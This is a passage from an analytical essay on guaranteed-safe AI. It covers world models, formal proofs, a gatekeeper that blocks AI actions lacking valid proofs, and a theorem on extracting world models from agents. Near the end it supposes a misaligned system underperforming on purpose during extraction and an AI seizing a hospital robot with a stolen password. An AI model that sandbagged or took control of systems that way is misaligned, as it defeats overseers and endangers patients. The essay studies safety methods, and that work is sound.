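The backup also needs a safe state to return to, such as a robot standing still. Nobody can recall a virus after its release, so deciding to release an engineered organism would require a model that is reliable far into the future. Dickson's argument about starting conditions is therefore weak for the corridor but strong for irreversible decisions like this one.

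### Will AI help in time?

In 2024, Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but expected the greatest difficulties to come earlier, in modelling and specification. Experts have already spent millions of hours on physics and biology without producing the necessary models, so Dickson doubted that expert-level AI would change much. If the approach had to wait for superintelligence, it would come too late to protect anyone from earlier AI systems.

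Ammann expected AI assistants to help much sooner, by drafting parts of a model for people to audit. As early evidence, Ammann cited WorldCoder and a formal mathematics benchmark on which success rates had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year.

AI has since written most of the xv6 kernel proof and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The Lean community certified the result in November 2026. Dickson's comparison of AI to an extra expert therefore now understates its ability in mathematics. Progress in modelling is less clear. AI systems now translate precise text very well, but the tests on open-ended situations found many omissions, and the newest models have not yet taken those tests.

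None of this shows that measurement has become much faster. Suppose a safety case takes ten months. If analysis takes eight of them and measurement two, making analysis 100 times as fast cuts the total to about 2.1 months. If measurement takes eight, the same speedup cuts the total only to about eight. AI can choose more informative tests or control laboratory robots, but cells still take time to grow, and hospital emergencies can't be sped up. Dickson seems to have been right about where the bottleneck would be, but too pessimistic about software, where most of the work is analysis.

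### Does a world model only move the problem?

Hatfield-Dodds thinks that engineers who prove a system safe relative to a world model have taken the safety problem and "just moved it around a bit", because they still have to convince others that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or would not happen.

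A world model can be easier to check than the AI system that relies on it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Similarly, ward staff can question the walking speed assumed in a hospital robot's world model, but they can do little with the weights of the neural network that drives the robot.

People can also reuse a model. Suppose a model takes 100 days to build, and verifying each release of the robot's software with it takes five days. Without the model, threat modelling and testing would take 20 days per release. The model saves time overall from the seventh release onwards, provided that new releases do not require major changes to it. A hospital that expects only two or three releases would spend less time without it.

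Threat modelling also relies on beliefs about the world. An engineer who asks why a nurse would or would not run into the robot is using an informal world model. The list of threats can also show what the formal model has to include, so the two methods work well together.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that large neural networks are far too big to verify. Ammann and Omohundro largely agree, and do not propose to verify them. In Omohundro's version, the AI system must submit a proof that each proposed action meets the specification, and a simple gatekeeper blocks any action without a valid proof.

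Omohundro goes further and argues that a complex system without a formal proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe. His claim is doubtful for ordinary accidents, since people have made many machines acceptably safe through testing and experience. It is more convincing when someone is attacking the system. If one message in a billion triggers a fault and the robot receives 1,000 random messages a day, the fault appears about once every 2,700 years. An attacker who tries a million random messages a second on a copy of the software would find the fault in about 17 minutes on average.

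In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates use closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but use the dangers of advanced AI to argue that it is important. Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another reader thought this unfair because *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was less than a year old and projects to test its ideas had only just begun.

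The verified software produced since then shows that proofs of this kind can take much less work with AI, but software is a closed domain, so this does not resolve the complaint. Ammann argues more convincingly that narrow successes could still matter, because secure software, power grids and water supplies would limit the damage that hostile people or AI systems could do. Hatfield-Dodds welcomed the prospect of better software security but did not regard it as an AI safety agenda in itself. ARIA's later turn to cybersecurity fits Ammann's narrower argument, but no one has yet demonstrated the larger claim about advanced AI in open environments.

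### The argument from dangerous capability

Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the complexity objection by arguing that many of the worst scenarios involve an AI system that makes complicated plans and carries them out reliably, which it could hardly do in a world too chaotic to predict. If AI can become that dangerous, they conclude, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

A theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives this some support. It shows how to work out an environment's probabilities from an agent's choices. Suppose an agent will pass a doorway 100 times and must choose between two goals, that somebody steps out on at most $k$ passes or that somebody steps out on more than $k$. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If somebody steps out on 30 per cent of passes, the agent switches goals when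 $k$ is about 30, so the switching point reveals the probability.

Let $P$ be the true probability of some step in the environment and $\hat P$ the estimate. If the agent can handle goals with up to $n$ parts, and its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, then

$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The estimate improves as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals. Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract world models from capable agents this way and use them for safety.

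The guarantee is weakest for rare events, which often matter most for safety. With $\delta$ at 0.1, the estimate is guaranteed to be within a tenth of the true value only if the agent can handle goals with about 220 parts when $P$ is one half, or about 220,000 parts when $P$ is one in 1,000. With goals of 101 parts, the error for the rarer event could be almost five times its probability, so an agent could meet the theorem's conditions and still ignore the event completely.

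The theorem also assumes a finite, unchanging and fully observed environment in which every state can eventually lead to every other. The last condition excludes permanent injury and death. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings and sometimes act at random, though the estimates from randomised agents are worse. The extended result still requires a finite, unchanging environment with no irreversible states.

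Even if an accurate model exists inside an agent, extracting it may take too long. Richens and colleagues tested their extraction method on an environment with 20 states and five actions. At a million estimates per second, covering every step of the largest corridor model considered earlier would take about 25,000 years. The method also requires the agent to try its best at every goal it receives, which a misaligned system might not do.

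People may not be able to understand what they extract either. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a neural network that accurately predicted the orbits of planets, even in solar systems it had not seen. When the researchers used it to predict forces, the results implied a nonsensical law of gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that gravitational forces failed to emerge inside such a network even after training on 20 billion tokens. These networks were small by current standards, but they show that accurate prediction can exist without an explanation people could audit.

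A dangerous plan also requires less knowledge than a safety proof. To take control of the hospital's robot, an AI system might need only one stolen password, and it could correct its mistakes along the way. The robot's defenders have to consider every route an attacker might use. The AI system's success would show that it knew enough to use one route, but would be little evidence of whether anyone could model the others.

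This argument also has a timing problem. It relies on a dangerous AI system already existing to show that a good enough model is possible, but people need the model before they let a powerful system act.
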